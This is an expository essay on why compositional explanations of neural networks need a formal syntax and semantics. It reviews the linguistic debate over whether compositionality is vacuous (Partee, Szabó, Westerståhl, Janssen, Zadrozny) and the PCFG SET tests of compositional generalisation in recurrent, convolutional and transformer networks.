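# Why a compositional explanation of a neural network needs a formal syntax and semantics, and why both are hard to choose

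## What does it mean to explain a neural network by its parts?

A compositional explanation of a neural network derives what the whole network does from what its parts do and how they connect. A mechanic can explain an engine this way because someone designed the engine in parts and knew what each part was for. A neural network's developers choose its architecture and training procedure, but its inner workings are produced by training, not designed. Whoever explains the network therefore has to supply both the list of parts and the account of what each part does.

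### Weights, activations and wiring

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the network's outputs fit the training data, and afterwards the weights normally stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from a particular input, so they change with the input. The smallest conventional unit, the neuron, multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design each layer takes its input from the layer before it.

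Most large language models use a design called the transformer. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network then keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. A typical layer has several attention heads in parallel, followed by a block of ordinary neurons. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much to draw on the other positions available to it, combines information from them in those proportions, and sends the result to that position.

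The residual stream is the running vector at each position. Heads and neuron blocks add their outputs to that vector instead of replacing it, so a head in layer 20 can use what a head in layer 3 added. The order of the layers is therefore only a rough guide to which component feeds which.

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute its activations exactly for any input, and can change any of them mid-computation to see what happens. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss how unusual this is. It is far more access than physicists have to what they study, yet the people who have it mostly cannot say how a network does what it does.

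### Reverse engineering in three stages

Mechanistic interpretability tries to close that gap. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that we understand a network's decision-making when we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Much of the earlier work on interpretability aimed to explain why a model made a particular decision, whereas mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems.

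How a person would solve a task is a poor guide to how a neural network solves it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might add and carry. The network instead used a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

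Reverse engineering, as Sharkey and colleagues set it out, has three stages, the same for a network as for an engine or a piece of software:

1. Decomposition: break the object into simpler parts.
2. Description: form hypotheses about the role of each part and about how the parts interact. For a network, this can mean asking what makes a component activate, or what its activation goes on to cause.
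3. Validation: test whether the hypotheses are correct.

If a test fails, the investigator has to improve either the decomposition or the descriptions, and the failure alone may not settle which of them was at fault. (Some researchers work in the opposite direction: they start with a human concept and search the network for a component that matches it.)

Decomposition deserves the most suspicion because the later stages work on the parts it produces. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that, with a bad decomposition, descriptions can be correct locally and still explain nothing about the whole. If an engine were sawn into one-centimetre cubes, for example, someone could correctly describe the metal in every cube, but the descriptions wouldn't explain why the wheels turn.

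### The principle of compositionality on one line of arithmetic

In the study of language, the idea that a whole gets its meaning from its parts is formulated as the principle of compositionality. As Partee states it in *Formal semantics*, what a complex expression means is a function of two things: what its parts mean and how the syntax combines them. The mode of combination matters because "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words but mean different things. Many writers credit the principle to the logician Gottlob Frege, but Janssen, in *Compositionality*, concludes that Frege seems never to have stated it as a principle in print and rejected it in his earlier work.

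Applying the principle requires a syntax and a semantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), a syntax specifies a set of expressions and the rules for deriving complex expressions from simpler ones. A semantics assigns a meaning to each expression.

Arithmetic shows both at work. Take the expression `(2+3)*4`. Its syntax has three basic expressions, the numerals 2, 3 and 4, and two rules, one for joining expressions with a plus sign and one for joining them with a multiplication sign. The semantics assigns a number to every node of the resulting tree:

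```
          *  (value 20)
         / \
        /   \
(value 5) +   4  (value 4)
       / \
      2   3  (values 2 and 3)
```

We compute the values from the bottom of the tree up, adding 2 and 3 to get 5, then multiplying 5 by 4 to get 20. Moving the brackets changes the tree, so `2+(3*4)` has the value 14 even though it has the same numerals and signs.

Written as an equation, the principle is

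m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).

Here a and b are written expressions. F is a rule of syntax that combines two expressions into a longer one, in this case by putting a plus sign between them and brackets around the result. The meaning map m takes an expression and returns its value, in this case a number. G is the operation on values that corresponds to F, in this case addition. F combines written expressions and G adds numbers, a difference that is easy to miss because both involve "plus".

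On the left side of the equation, we join "2" and "3" into "(2+3)" and then interpret the whole expression, which gives 5. On the right side, we interpret "2" and "3" as numbers first and then add them, which also gives 5. Each syntax rule needs its own G, so G is multiplication for the rule that uses the multiplication sign. Applying the equation at both nodes gives (2 + 3) × 4 = 20. When every rule has a matching operation, m is a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism.

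Some meaning maps fail this requirement. Suppose m returned only "small" for values up to 4 and "large" for anything above. Then the numbers in `1+1` and `2+3` would all be small, but the first sum would be small and the second large. No operation G can return both answers from the same pair of inputs, so these meanings are too coarse for the syntax, which hasn't changed.

A richer notion of meaning often repairs such a failure. Janssen's example is the expression `x+1` in a programming language, whose value depends on what the computer has stored for x. If x is 7, the expression denotes 8. The equation holds again if the meaning of `x+1` is a function from memory states to numbers rather than a single number. Similarly, a neuron's activation varies from input to input, so it cannot be the neuron's fixed meaning, but the map from the neuron's inputs to its output can.

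Let a and b be two successive layers of a plain network. F feeds the output of the first into the second, m maps each layer to the mathematical function it computes, and G applies those functions in sequence. The equation then holds for every such network, trained or untrained, because applying layers in sequence is all the network does. But this explains almost nothing, since the "meaning" of each layer is still a formula with perhaps millions of weights. Satisfying the equation is therefore easy, and any insight has to come from a better choice of parts and meanings.

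### Same outputs and same steps

An explanation can also be false of its network, and there are two standards for judging this. Behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the network. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this stricter standard "explanatory faithfulness" and insist that an explanation does not meet it if it reaches the same outputs by a different algorithm.

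Two sorting programs illustrate the difference. Both turn the list 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4. One uses insertion sort, which goes through the list from left to right and puts each number in its place among those already sorted, so the list becomes 1, 3, 4, 2 and then 1, 2, 3, 4. The other uses merge sort, which splits the list into halves, sorts each half to get 1, 3 and 2, 4, and then merges them. Someone who explains the second program as an insertion sort will predict its output correctly on every list, so the explanation has perfect behavioural faithfulness even though it gets the steps wrong. The error shows up when someone interferes with the program. If the merging step fails and the program just places the sorted halves end to end, it returns 1, 3, 2, 4, which nobody could have predicted from the insertion-sort explanation.

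Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the stricter standard for networks as a matter of degree. The explanation, run as an algorithm, predicts an intermediate state s_i for each layer i. The network, run on the same input, has activations x_i at that layer. The explanation is more faithful the more closely s_i matches x_i over a stated distribution of inputs. An explanation may therefore be faithful on English prose but not on computer code, so a claim of faithfulness is incomplete unless it names the distribution.

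They place this standard at the middle level of a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and its physical implementation. A network's implementation consists of matrix multiplications on chips. People already know essentially everything about these in formal terms, but they don't know the algorithm.

Comparing states layer by layer already treats layers as the parts. Gauderis and colleagues see no guarantee that the boundaries between layers fall where intelligible units of computation begin and end. A computation that spans several layers can be flattened into fewer or spread over more, and researchers have found circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together) that run across layers. So we have to decide what a network's steps are before we can test whether an explanation matches them.

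### What "semantics" refers to

This literature's vocabulary can mislead readers who know the terms from linguistics or ordinary English. In linguistics, semantics is the study of what expressions mean. According to Partee, formal semanticists mostly analyse meaning through truth, reference and possible situations, and most of them regard meaning as independent of anyone's mind.

Gauderis and colleagues define syntax and semantics using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. Their syntax is a diagram of boxes connected by wires, in which a box might stand for a neuron, a layer or an attention head. Their semantics is the content of the boxes, such as learned functions or matrices, and a structure-preserving map connects the diagram to this content. They put the human-interpretable terms for describing a box in a third collection, separate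 from the syntax and semantics.

The syntax of a neuron in an image classifier is its position in the wiring. Its semantics, in the category-theoretic sense, is the function it computes, which is a weighted sum of certain inputs with negative results set to zero. Most people would say the neuron's meaning is a human description such as "it detects fur", but "semantics" in these papers excludes such descriptions. The distinction matters because the weights determine the function, so anyone can check it by calculation, while the description is a hypothesis that further images may refute. For example, the neuron may respond to any fine, repetitive texture, including carpets.

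### The claim to be examined

Gauderis and colleagues write that compositionality is "not theory-neutral" because it needs a formal theory of the parts and their structure, and another of what the parts mean. They take this point from *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019), which presents tests of whether networks trained on language-like tasks generalise compositionally. Hupkes and colleagues argue that without those theories the principle of compositionality is formally vacuous, since even a scheme that treats each whole expression as a single part with its own meaning would satisfy it.

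In *The Case for Compositionality*, Szabó (2008) calls the usual wording of the principle of compositionality theory-neutral and thinks the vagueness of "meaning" and "structure" is no legitimate complaint against it. He says speakers know enough about both to get started, for instance that "John kissed" is not a constituent of "John kissed Mary". That is a fair defence for language, but it is hard to see how it could apply to networks, because nobody has a similar intuition about whether a neuron, a head or some scattered set of weights is a constituent of a transformer.

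For neural networks, researchers have to find both the syntax and the semantics. According to Gauderis and colleagues, the central difficulty is finding a pair that is faithful to the model's mechanisms and also useful for human understanding. Their workshop paper also proposes a formal criterion for making the choice. A complete list of the weights is faithful but useless to a reader, whereas an easily understood description such as "It detects fur" may be false. The premise that some syntax and semantics must be in place comes from Hupkes and colleagues; Gauderis and colleagues add the requirement that the same choice be both faithful and useful.

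## Why is compositionality empty until a syntax and a semantics are fixed?

Linguists and logicians have argued since the early 1980s over the claim that the principle of compositionality is empty without a theory of the parts and of their meanings. Barbara Partee made a version of this claim in 1984, in a passage quoted in Groenendijk and Stokhof's *Why compositionality?*. She wrote that the principle becomes precise only once someone has supplied explicit theories of syntax and meaning, and has also specified what "is a function of" requires. She had no doubt that natural languages can be described compositionally if the syntax is loose enough and the meanings are rich enough. In her view, people who challenge the principle are usually arguing that it conflicts with another constraint they have good reason to keep.

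### Neutral wording, partisan verdicts

Szabó calls the usual wording theory-neutral, but he quotes the same passage and accepts some of it. He illustrates Partee's point with the sentence "An ambassador was sent to every country". It can mean that a single ambassador went to all the countries, or that each country got an ambassador, possibly a different one. The sentence seems to have only one grammatical structure, and none of its words seems ambiguous. If that is right, the meaning of the whole depends on something besides the parts and their arrangement, and the principle is false of English.

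Most linguists keep compositionality and reject one of the apparent facts that together conflict with it. Some hold that the sentence has a single meaning that leaves the order of "an" and "every" open. Others posit a second grammatical structure, in which a phrase has moved without any audible change, and others give the phrases several related meanings. Bertrand Russell gave up the principle because he firmly believed, among other things about meaning, that a phrase like "an ambassador" has no meaning of its own. He kept a weaker principle that covers only expressions whose parts all have meanings.

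Szabó therefore accepts that the principle has consequences only when combined with further commitments. He doesn't think this is a flaw in its wording, since we can also argue about whether an object's physical properties depend on those of its parts without having a final list of physical properties. His position is compatible with Partee's. Linguists with opposite theories can all use the same wording, as Szabó holds. But they will reach different verdicts on the ambassador sentence, and each verdict depends on a theory of syntax and meaning, as Partee holds.

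It is hard to describe a violation of compositionality that nobody could explain away. Szabó imagines that "Grass is green" means that grass is green when said on a weekday, and that grass is not green when said at a weekend. The sentence's meaning would then depend on the day of the week, which seems to violate compositionality. But a defender could reply that the word "green" changes its meaning at weekends, or that the weekend sentence contains an unpronounced "not", and either reply would remove the violation. Only independent evidence about the word or the grammar could rule out such a reply.

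Partee's request for more detail about "is a function of" also matters. Szabó finds three ambiguities in the standard wording, which give eight readings. Some of these allow any rule for combining meanings, even one that tells us to flip a coin whenever we interpret a phrase like "every man" and let the phrase range over blue things if the coin lands on tails and red things otherwise. Nobody who favours such a reading wants that rule, so they must have in mind restrictions on how meanings may combine. Szabó points out that the theoretical substance comes from those restrictions.

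### The substitution test

Once someone has supplied a syntax and a semantics, there is a definite way to find out whether the semantics is compositional. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, sets it out. Take two expressions with the same meaning and put each of them into the same place in a larger expression, using the same rule. If the two larger expressions ever differ in meaning, the semantics is not compositional. If they never differ, it is. (He assumes that a rule that applies to an expression also applies to its synonyms.)

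This substitution test is equivalent to the equation m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)). G receives only meanings, so it cannot return different results for synonyms. Conversely, if the test never fails, we can construct G as a list. For each pair of meanings, we find any two expressions that have them, combine the expressions and write down the meaning of the result. Because the test never fails, any choice of expressions gives the same entry. The list counts as a function even if it is infinite and follows no pattern. In a later paper, *Questions about Compositionality*, Westerståhl warns that "determine" in the usual wording means only that such a function exists. It does not mean that anyone could work out the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts.

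A well-known failure involves these two short texts:

- A man is walking in the park. He whistles.
- It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park. He whistles.

The opening sentences are true in the same circumstances, so they are synonyms if a sentence's meaning is just the conditions under which it is true. But "he" can refer to the man in the park only in the first text, so the texts differ in meaning and the semantics is not compositional. Groenendijk and Stokhof responded with a "dynamic" notion of meaning, which also includes what a sentence makes available to later sentences. On that notion the opening sentences are not synonyms, and the semantics is compositional again.

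Westerståhl points out that a compositional rule for combining an adjective with a noun need not pick out the things to which both words apply. The rule for "male cat" does, but white wine is not white in the way that paper is, and some writers have concluded that adjective-noun combinations are not compositional. To prove a failure under the test, one would need another adjective that applies to exactly the same things as "white" but yields a different set of things when put before "wine", and he knows of none.

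A semantics without synonyms passes automatically, since there is nothing to substitute. Several of the proofs that compositionality is empty depend on this loophole.

### Janssen's theorem: any meanings, with an invented syntax

Janssen proved that, for any language an algorithm can generate, a compositional semantics can produce any computable assignment of meanings. In his proof, he keeps the meanings and constructs a grammar to fit them.

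The grammar imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. We can write the machine's situation at each moment as a string containing the symbols on the tape and a mark that shows the machine's state and position. Each instruction becomes a grammar rule that turns one such string into the next. If an instruction is "in state q1, on reading s, move right and go into state q2", the matching rule turns "q1 s" into "s q2" and leaves the rest of the string unchanged. The machine eventually produces a sentence with an end mark, such as "dogs bark#", and a last rule deletes the "#".

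For the semantics, Janssen copies all these strings and rules but replaces the last rule, which deletes the end mark, with one that computes whatever meaning we wanted "dogs bark" to have. The meaning assignment is now a structure-preserving map. But the "meaning" of each string is just a copy of the string until the last step, which produces the whole meaning of the sentence at once. In this grammar, the last rule builds "dogs bark" from a single input, the string "dogs bark#", rather than from the parts "dogs" and "bark".

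Westerståhl objects that the construction does not follow the language's own structure. If English has a natural grammar, the machine's rules do not reflect it, so they cannot be used to refute the claim that English, with its own grammar, fails the substitution test. He adds that without a given structure, the question of compositionality does not arise. Janssen himself agrees that the theorem does not help anyone find a semantics, because the proof assumes we already have a meaning assignment, and finding one is the hard part.

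### Van Benthem's argument: any operations, if only words have fixed meanings

The logician Johan van Benthem's argument, which Westerståhl quotes, leaves the syntax unchanged. It applies to a grammar in which every expression has exactly one derivation, like arithmetic with all its brackets. Algebraists call such a syntax free. We can choose any meaning for each basic expression and any semantic operation for each rule, as long as the operation takes the right number of inputs. There is then exactly one way to extend these choices to every complex expression so that the equation holds, because we can compute the meanings upwards from the basic expressions.

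For example, we can give the numerals 2, 3 and 4 their usual values but interpret the plus sign as multiplication and the multiplication sign as addition. The expression `(2+3)*4` then evaluates to 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. This interpretation is still a structure-preserving map. Van Benthem concluded that compositionality by itself places no significant constraint on a theory of meaning.

The arithmetic example also shows what is wrong with that conclusion. Anyone who knows that `(2+3)*4` is 20 will reject the interpretation because it gives a complex expression the wrong value. Westerståhl objects that van Benthem fixes only the meanings of words, whereas serious disputes about compositionality also involve beliefs about the meanings of whole expressions. In the example of the man in the park, we already believe that the opening sentences are synonymous and that the complete texts are not, and no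 choice of operations can satisfy both beliefs.

### Zadrozny's theorem: meanings as lookup tables

*From compositional to systematic semantics* (Zadrozny, 1994) proves a theorem that escapes both objections. Its syntax only joins visible pieces end to end, and anyone can recover the original meaning of every expression, including complex ones. Zadrozny instead changes the meaning that each expression contributes to larger ones.

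In mathematics, a function is a set of pairs, each of which matches an input with an output. Let m be the original meaning map, and write s.t for the expression s followed by the expression t. Zadrozny defines a new meaning for each expression s:

μ(s) = {(s, m(s))} ∪ {(μ(t), μ(s.t)) : t can follow s}.

In μ(s), the pair (s, m(s)) stores the original meaning of s, and the other pairs match each possible continuation t with the new meaning of the combined expression. Applying μ(s) means looking up the right pair. Applying it to μ(t) gives μ(s.t), so the new meanings are compositional. Applying it to s itself gives m(s), so the original meaning can still be recovered.

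He tries it out on an idiom. The "high seas" are the open sea, and nothing about them is high in the sense in which a wall is high. Take a language with only five expressions, in which "high" can precede "wall" or "seas". The new meanings are:

```
μ(wall)      = { (wall, m(wall)) }
μ(seas)      = { (seas, m(seas)) }
μ(high.wall) = { (high.wall, a wall of great height) }
μ(high.seas) = { (high.seas, the open sea) }
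μ(high)      = { (high, m(high)),
                 (μ(wall), μ(high.wall)),
                 (μ(seas), μ(high.seas)) }
```

To interpret "high seas", we apply μ(high) to μ(seas). The table for "high" pairs μ(seas) with μ(high.seas), and applying μ(high.seas) to the expression "high.seas" gives the open sea. "High wall" works the same way, so the idiom is as compositional as the ordinary phrase under the formal definition.

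Zadrozny acknowledges that his construction defines "high" case by case, and that the regularity we'd expect compositionality to capture, which links a high wall with a high building, plays no role in it. Requiring the meanings to be computable would not exclude the construction, because if m is computable then so is μ. He also notes that the construction could start from single letters instead of words.

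In a language where an expression can follow itself, μ(s) must be one of its own inputs. Ordinary set theory does not allow this, so Zadrozny uses a variant in which sets can contain themselves. In this variant, every well-formed system of equations defining such sets has exactly one solution.

Westerståhl thinks the exotic sets are unnecessary, since ordinary sets allow almost the same listing. His main complaint is that the construction evades the problem. Suppose a1 and a2 have the same original meaning but yield different meanings when each is put in front of b, so that m fails the substitution test. The table for a1 contains (a1, m(a1)) and the table for a2 contains (a2, m(a2)), so the two expressions have different new meanings. This removes the counterexample, but nobody has given a reason to think a1 and a2 ever differed in meaning.

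If moves like this are allowed, Westerståhl says, there is a much shorter one. Define

m'(a) = (a, m(a)).

The new meaning of an expression is the expression paired with its old meaning. So "high seas" now means the pair of the words "high seas" and the open sea. No two expressions can have the same new meaning, so the new meaning function m' automatically passes the substitution test, and we can recover the old meaning from the second member of each pair. This trick is obviously trivial. Westerståhl claims that we learn no more from the theorems of Janssen, van Benthem and Zadrozny than from this trick about whether compositionality has content.

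### Lappin and Zadrozny's reply about synonyms

The reply came from Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. They point to a second version of the construction, which Zadrozny had also published in 1994. It stores the original meaning under a neutral end-of-expression sign, $, instead of under the expression's own name:

μ(s) = {($, m(s))} ∪ {(μ(t), μ(s.t)) : t can follow s}.

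This version can preserve synonyms. Suppose "lofty" and "high" have the same original meaning, "lofty wall" means the same as "high wall", and the language has no other nouns. Their tables then have the same contents, so the two words have the same new meaning. Lappin and Zadrozny prove the general result by swapping the names of two synonyms throughout the equations. The swap leaves the equations unchanged, and since they have only one solution, the synonyms must have the same new meaning.

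Now suppose we add "seas" to the language and let "lofty seas" mean tall waves. The tables for "high" and "lofty" then differ, so the two words are no longer synonyms. Lappin and Zadrozny distinguish ordinary synonymy from a stricter kind, which requires that we can exchange two expressions everywhere without changing the meaning of anything. Any compositional semantics has to give different meanings to words that fail the stricter standard, so they think it unfair to criticize theirs for doing so.

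They are right about that, and the construction abolishes all synonyms only in its first version. In an appendix they concede that storing the meaning under the expression's own name makes spelling part of meaning. But their reply doesn't show that compositionality is empty. If m fails the substitution test, μ passes only because it assigns different meanings, and m is still not compositional.

Westerståhl's *Questions about Compositionality* describes a way to construct compositional meanings, due to the logician Wilfrid Hodges. Hodges starts from the meanings of sentences and puts two expressions into one class if we can exchange them in every sentence without changing what the sentence means. The classes then serve as the new meanings. The idea goes back to Frege's advice to ask for a word's meaning only in the context of a sentence. As long as every expression occurs in some sentence,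 the new meanings are always compositional. But sentences that were synonymous all stay synonymous only if exchanging them inside larger sentences never changed what the larger sentences meant. We therefore learn nothing from the existence of a compositional substitute, since one is guaranteed, but we do learn something from how far it differs from the original.

Lappin and Zadrozny also argue that a theory of meaning can be systematic without being compositional. For example, the parts of the ambassador sentence could determine a set of possible readings, from which the context selects one. Several linguists have developed such theories. Szabó, however, says that one way to save the principle is to assign a single meaning that leaves the order open. Both descriptions can be correct, depending on whether we call the set or the individual reading the meaning. If the set depends only on the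 meanings of the parts and the rule that combines them, then it is compositional, but the individual readings are not.

### Two grammars for the same numerals

To give the principle content, Zadrozny proposed calling a semantics "systematic" if its meaning function belongs to a class stated in advance. He used two grammars for ordinary numerals to show that such a restriction can have consequences. Both grammars generate the same strings of digits, and in both a numeral means the number it stands for.

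In the grammar N D, we build a longer numeral by writing a digit after a shorter numeral. The semantic operation multiplies the value of the shorter numeral by 10 and adds the value of the digit. So "27" is "2" followed by "7", and its value is 10 × 2 + 7. Similarly, "207" is "20" followed by "7", and its value is 10 × 20 + 7.

The grammar D N puts the digit in front, so "27" is "2" followed by "7", and "207" is "2" followed by "07". The 2 counts for 20 in "27" and for 200 in "207", depending on how many digits follow it. Zadrozny proved that no polynomial in the values of the two parts gives the right value for every numeral. If we put the digit 1 in front of a numeral with value y, the result must be 10 + y for one-digit numerals, 100 + y for numerals from 10 to 99, 1000 + y for numerals from 100 to 999, and so on. A polynomial of degree k that agrees with a straight line at more than k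 points is that line. Some range contains more than k numbers, so the polynomial would have to equal that range's line everywhere, which would make it wrong in all the other ranges.

Janssen had already proved the stronger result that, under the grammar D N (a digit followed by a numeral), no function of any kind can give the value of a numeral from the values of its parts. The numerals "7" and "07" have the same value, but writing 2 in front of each gives "27" and "207", which have different values. The grammar therefore fails the substitution test. Banning numerals that begin with zero doesn't help, because "207" has "07" as one of its parts.

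In his other example, Zadrozny asks for a semantics on which "a or (b and c)" means what "(a or b) and c" ordinarily means, and he shows that no formula of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, can provide it. Suppose a is true. The result should be true if b is false and c is true, but false if b is true and c is false. Since "b and c" is false in both cases, the same inputs would have to give different outputs, which again no function can do. The plain substitution test is therefore enough in both of his examples of failure, and the restriction to a special class of functions adds nothing.

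The restriction is more useful where the test succeeds. Suppose we know the grammar is N D and allow only operations of the form pN + qD + r, where N and D are the values of the parts. The value of "00" gives r = 0, the value of "10" then gives p = 10, and the value of "01" gives q = 1. These three observations determine what the theory predicts for every numeral, so it could fail on any further numeral we check. Zadrozny notes that if we allow polynomials of any degree, one of them will fit any values we like on a finite set of numerals.

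There are two ways to repair D N. Janssen changes the syntax, so that the digit goes at the end, which gives N D. The alternative is to change the meanings. Let a numeral mean its value together with its length, so that "7" means (7, 1) and "07" means (7, 2). Writing the digit d in front of a numeral with value n and length k gives

(d × 10^k + n, k + 1).

Putting 2 in front of "7" gives (27, 2), and putting it in front of "07" gives (207, 3). Compositionality is back, at a cost in synonyms:

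| Grammar | Meaning of a numeral | Are "7" and "007" synonyms? | Compositional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N D | value | yes | yes |
| D N | value | yes | no |
| D N | value and length | no | yes |

Once meanings include both value and length, no two numerals are synonyms, just as in Westerståhl's trick with pairs. A value and a length together identify a single string of digits. For example, only "007" has the value 7 and the length 3. Any compositional semantics that keeps D N and lets us recover the values must also give every numeral a different meaning. If two numerals have the same value but different lengths, writing a 1 in front of each makes their values different, so the original numerals cannot have the same meaning. The repair is still better than Westerståhl's trick in one respect, because one line of arithmetic covers numerals of every length, and anyone can use it to work out a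 numeral they have never seen. Zadrozny wanted this kind of regularity, but the principle of compositionality alone does not require it.

Janssen can make his repair freely because nobody minds how we divide written numerals. We have less freedom with spoken ones. Szabó finds it plausible that "eighty two" is a part of "five hundred eighty two" and that "fifty eight" is not, but he says that by far the simplest way to work out the number is to multiply 58 by ten and add 2. If there is independent evidence for the grammar of English number words, a theorist can't rearrange that grammar to suit the arithmetic.

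### Hypothesis or rule of method

The theorems don't settle what kind of principle compositionality is. Janssen treats it as a method for designing a syntax and a semantics together, and defends it by its results. One of his examples is the programming expression `a[7]`, which refers to the seventh entry in a stored series called `a`. Some computer scientists interpreted programs in a model that contained only memory cells and their contents. In that model `a[7]` had a meaning but `a` had none, and the rules for proving things about programs were complicated. Compositionality requires `a` to have a meaning too, which can be a function from numbers to cells. Giving `a` this meaning simplifies the proof rules.

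Janssen doesn't think the principle is vacuous. It excludes several existing theories, and there is no recipe for satisfying it in an interesting way. But he expects that a more abstract syntax or notion of meaning can always handle the difficult cases. He would give up the principle only if it too often led to needlessly complicated treatments.

Groenendijk and Stokhof describe something close to this as the received view among formal semanticists. On that view, compositionality is a choice about how to do semantics unless there are independently motivated constraints on syntax or meaning, in which case whether a language can satisfy it is a real question. But they add that the answer is only as empirical as the constraints, and that general principles about the nature of meaning are seldom empirical. They conclude that compositionality is, at least to some extent, a methodological choice.

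Westerståhl, in *Questions about Compositionality*, agrees that questions about compositionality are never completely empirical, because they depend on a syntactic and semantic analysis. He doesn't think this makes them unusual, since most scientific questions also depend on theory. Once the analysis is given, whether compositionality holds has a definite answer, which can be no.

His clearest example of a negative answer is quotation. Szabó notes that "woodchuck" and "groundhog" are synonyms, but the phrases "the word 'woodchuck'" and "the word 'groundhog'" refer to different words. Westerståhl gives a general proof for languages that can quote their own sentences and describe how they are spelled. If sentences that differ in truth value always differ in meaning, then either no two sentences in such a language are synonyms or its semantics is not compositional. The theorems therefore do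 not make compositionality automatic. One can exclude quotation from the language or weaken the principle to allow for it.

Szabó also proposes treating the history of semantics as evidence. Semanticists have often replaced a theory that failed the test with a compositional one that analysed meaning more deeply, as in the example of the man in the park. If they kept succeeding, that would support the hypothesis that natural languages are compositional. Even if some constructions never received a compositional analysis, the hypothesis might still hold for large parts of a language. Szabó groups the principle with other bold hypotheses in linguistics, such as the idea that every syntactic operation combines exactly two things. Pelletier (1994) was more sceptical. He found that the arguments on both sides left supporters of compositionality with a "warm fuzzy feeling" but did not establish whether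 it is true or false.

Much of this disagreement is about which question to ask. Janssen's advice is for someone who is still designing an analysis and can change the parts or the meanings, whereas Westerståhl's verdicts concern a finished analysis that someone is prepared to defend. The difficult cases lie between the two, where a theorist has changed the meanings to make the analysis compositional and has to show that the change was more than a trick. Van Benthem and Westerståhl, who took opposite sides in the argument about free algebras, later wrote about such cases together. *Compositionality in Context* (Baltag, van Benthem and Westerståhl, 2020) still describes the principle's status as a matter of debate. It endorses the computer scientist Samson Abramsky's remark that one obtains compositionality by adding the right parameters to meanings, such as length in the case of numerals.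 Abramsky allowed that one could carry this to the point of triviality, but he thought that finding the right parameter usually takes some genuine insight into the structure at hand.

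## How far do tests of compositionality in networks depend on the grammar the tester supplies?

A network can give the right answer to every arithmetic problem without using the grammar of arithmetic. To test whether it works compositionally, a tester has to supply a syntax and a semantics and compare the network with them. Behavioural tests use only the network's outputs for this comparison, while representational tests use its activations or weights.

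### Five tests on an invented language

Hupkes and colleagues built their behavioural tests around an artificial task called PCFG SET. Each input is a string of nested instructions for editing sequences of symbols, and the network has to output the edited sequence. For example, the correct output for `append swap F G H , repeat I J` is H G F I J I J, because `swap` exchanges the first and last symbols, `repeat` writes the sequence twice and `append` joins the two results.

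PCFG SET uses an invented language because results on English are hard to interpret. A network trained on English may fail because compositional rules did little to help it fit the data, or succeed through shortcuts. The designers of PCFG SET wrote the rules for both structure and meaning, so both are known for every expression. They generated about 100,000 examples, with lengths and depths of nesting similar to those of English sentences.

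They trained three kinds of network: a recurrent network, which reads the input one token at a time, a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring tokens, and a transformer. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Test | What the tester has to assume | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | the right output for each input | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | which pieces are separate parts | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
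| Productivity | that the rules apply at any length | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity, synonyms in similar contexts | which words are synonyms | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Substitutivity, one synonym only in the simplest inputs | which words are synonyms | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Localism | how the parts are bracketed | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralisation | which outputs follow the rules and which are exceptions | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

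These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Hupkes and colleagues took their settings from earlier papers without tuning them, and they warn against drawing general conclusions about the three designs from the scores.

Systematicity is the ability to recombine familiar parts. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". To test for systematicity, Hupkes and colleagues removed four pairs of adjacent functions, such as `swap repeat`, from the training data, but kept each function in other combinations. All three networks did much worse on the missing pairs than on ordinary test data.

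This test assumes that each function is a separate part. But a network might learn pairs such as `repeat copy` as single units, and so process `repeat copy swap echo X` in two steps instead of four. It could recombine such units well and still fail on a pair it had not seen in training. Hupkes and colleagues think this may explain the low scores, although the functions in the missing pairs were also slightly rarer in training. They point out that any network that handles new inputs must have some parts and some way of recombining them. They want to know whether these are the parts and rules we believe the language has.

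To test productivity, they trained the networks on inputs with up to eight functions and tested them on inputs with nine or more. The transformer got half of these right and the other two less than a third. The test assumes that rules apply at any length, which is true of PCFG SET because its designers wrote it that way. The assumption is more controversial for natural language, since no one can produce an infinitely long sentence.

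The substitutivity test applies the substitution test to a network. Hupkes and colleagues added words such as `swap_syn`, which does exactly what `swap` does, and measured how often exchanging the two left the network's output unchanged. A high score is ambiguous, since the outputs may agree only because both are correct. They therefore also measured agreement when at least one output was wrong, using the version of the test in which the new word had appeared only in the simplest inputs. The transformer's outputs agreed in 34% of these cases, the recurrent network's in 14% and the convolutional network's in 9%. So words that are synonyms in the tester's semantics weren't fully interchangeable for any of the networks.

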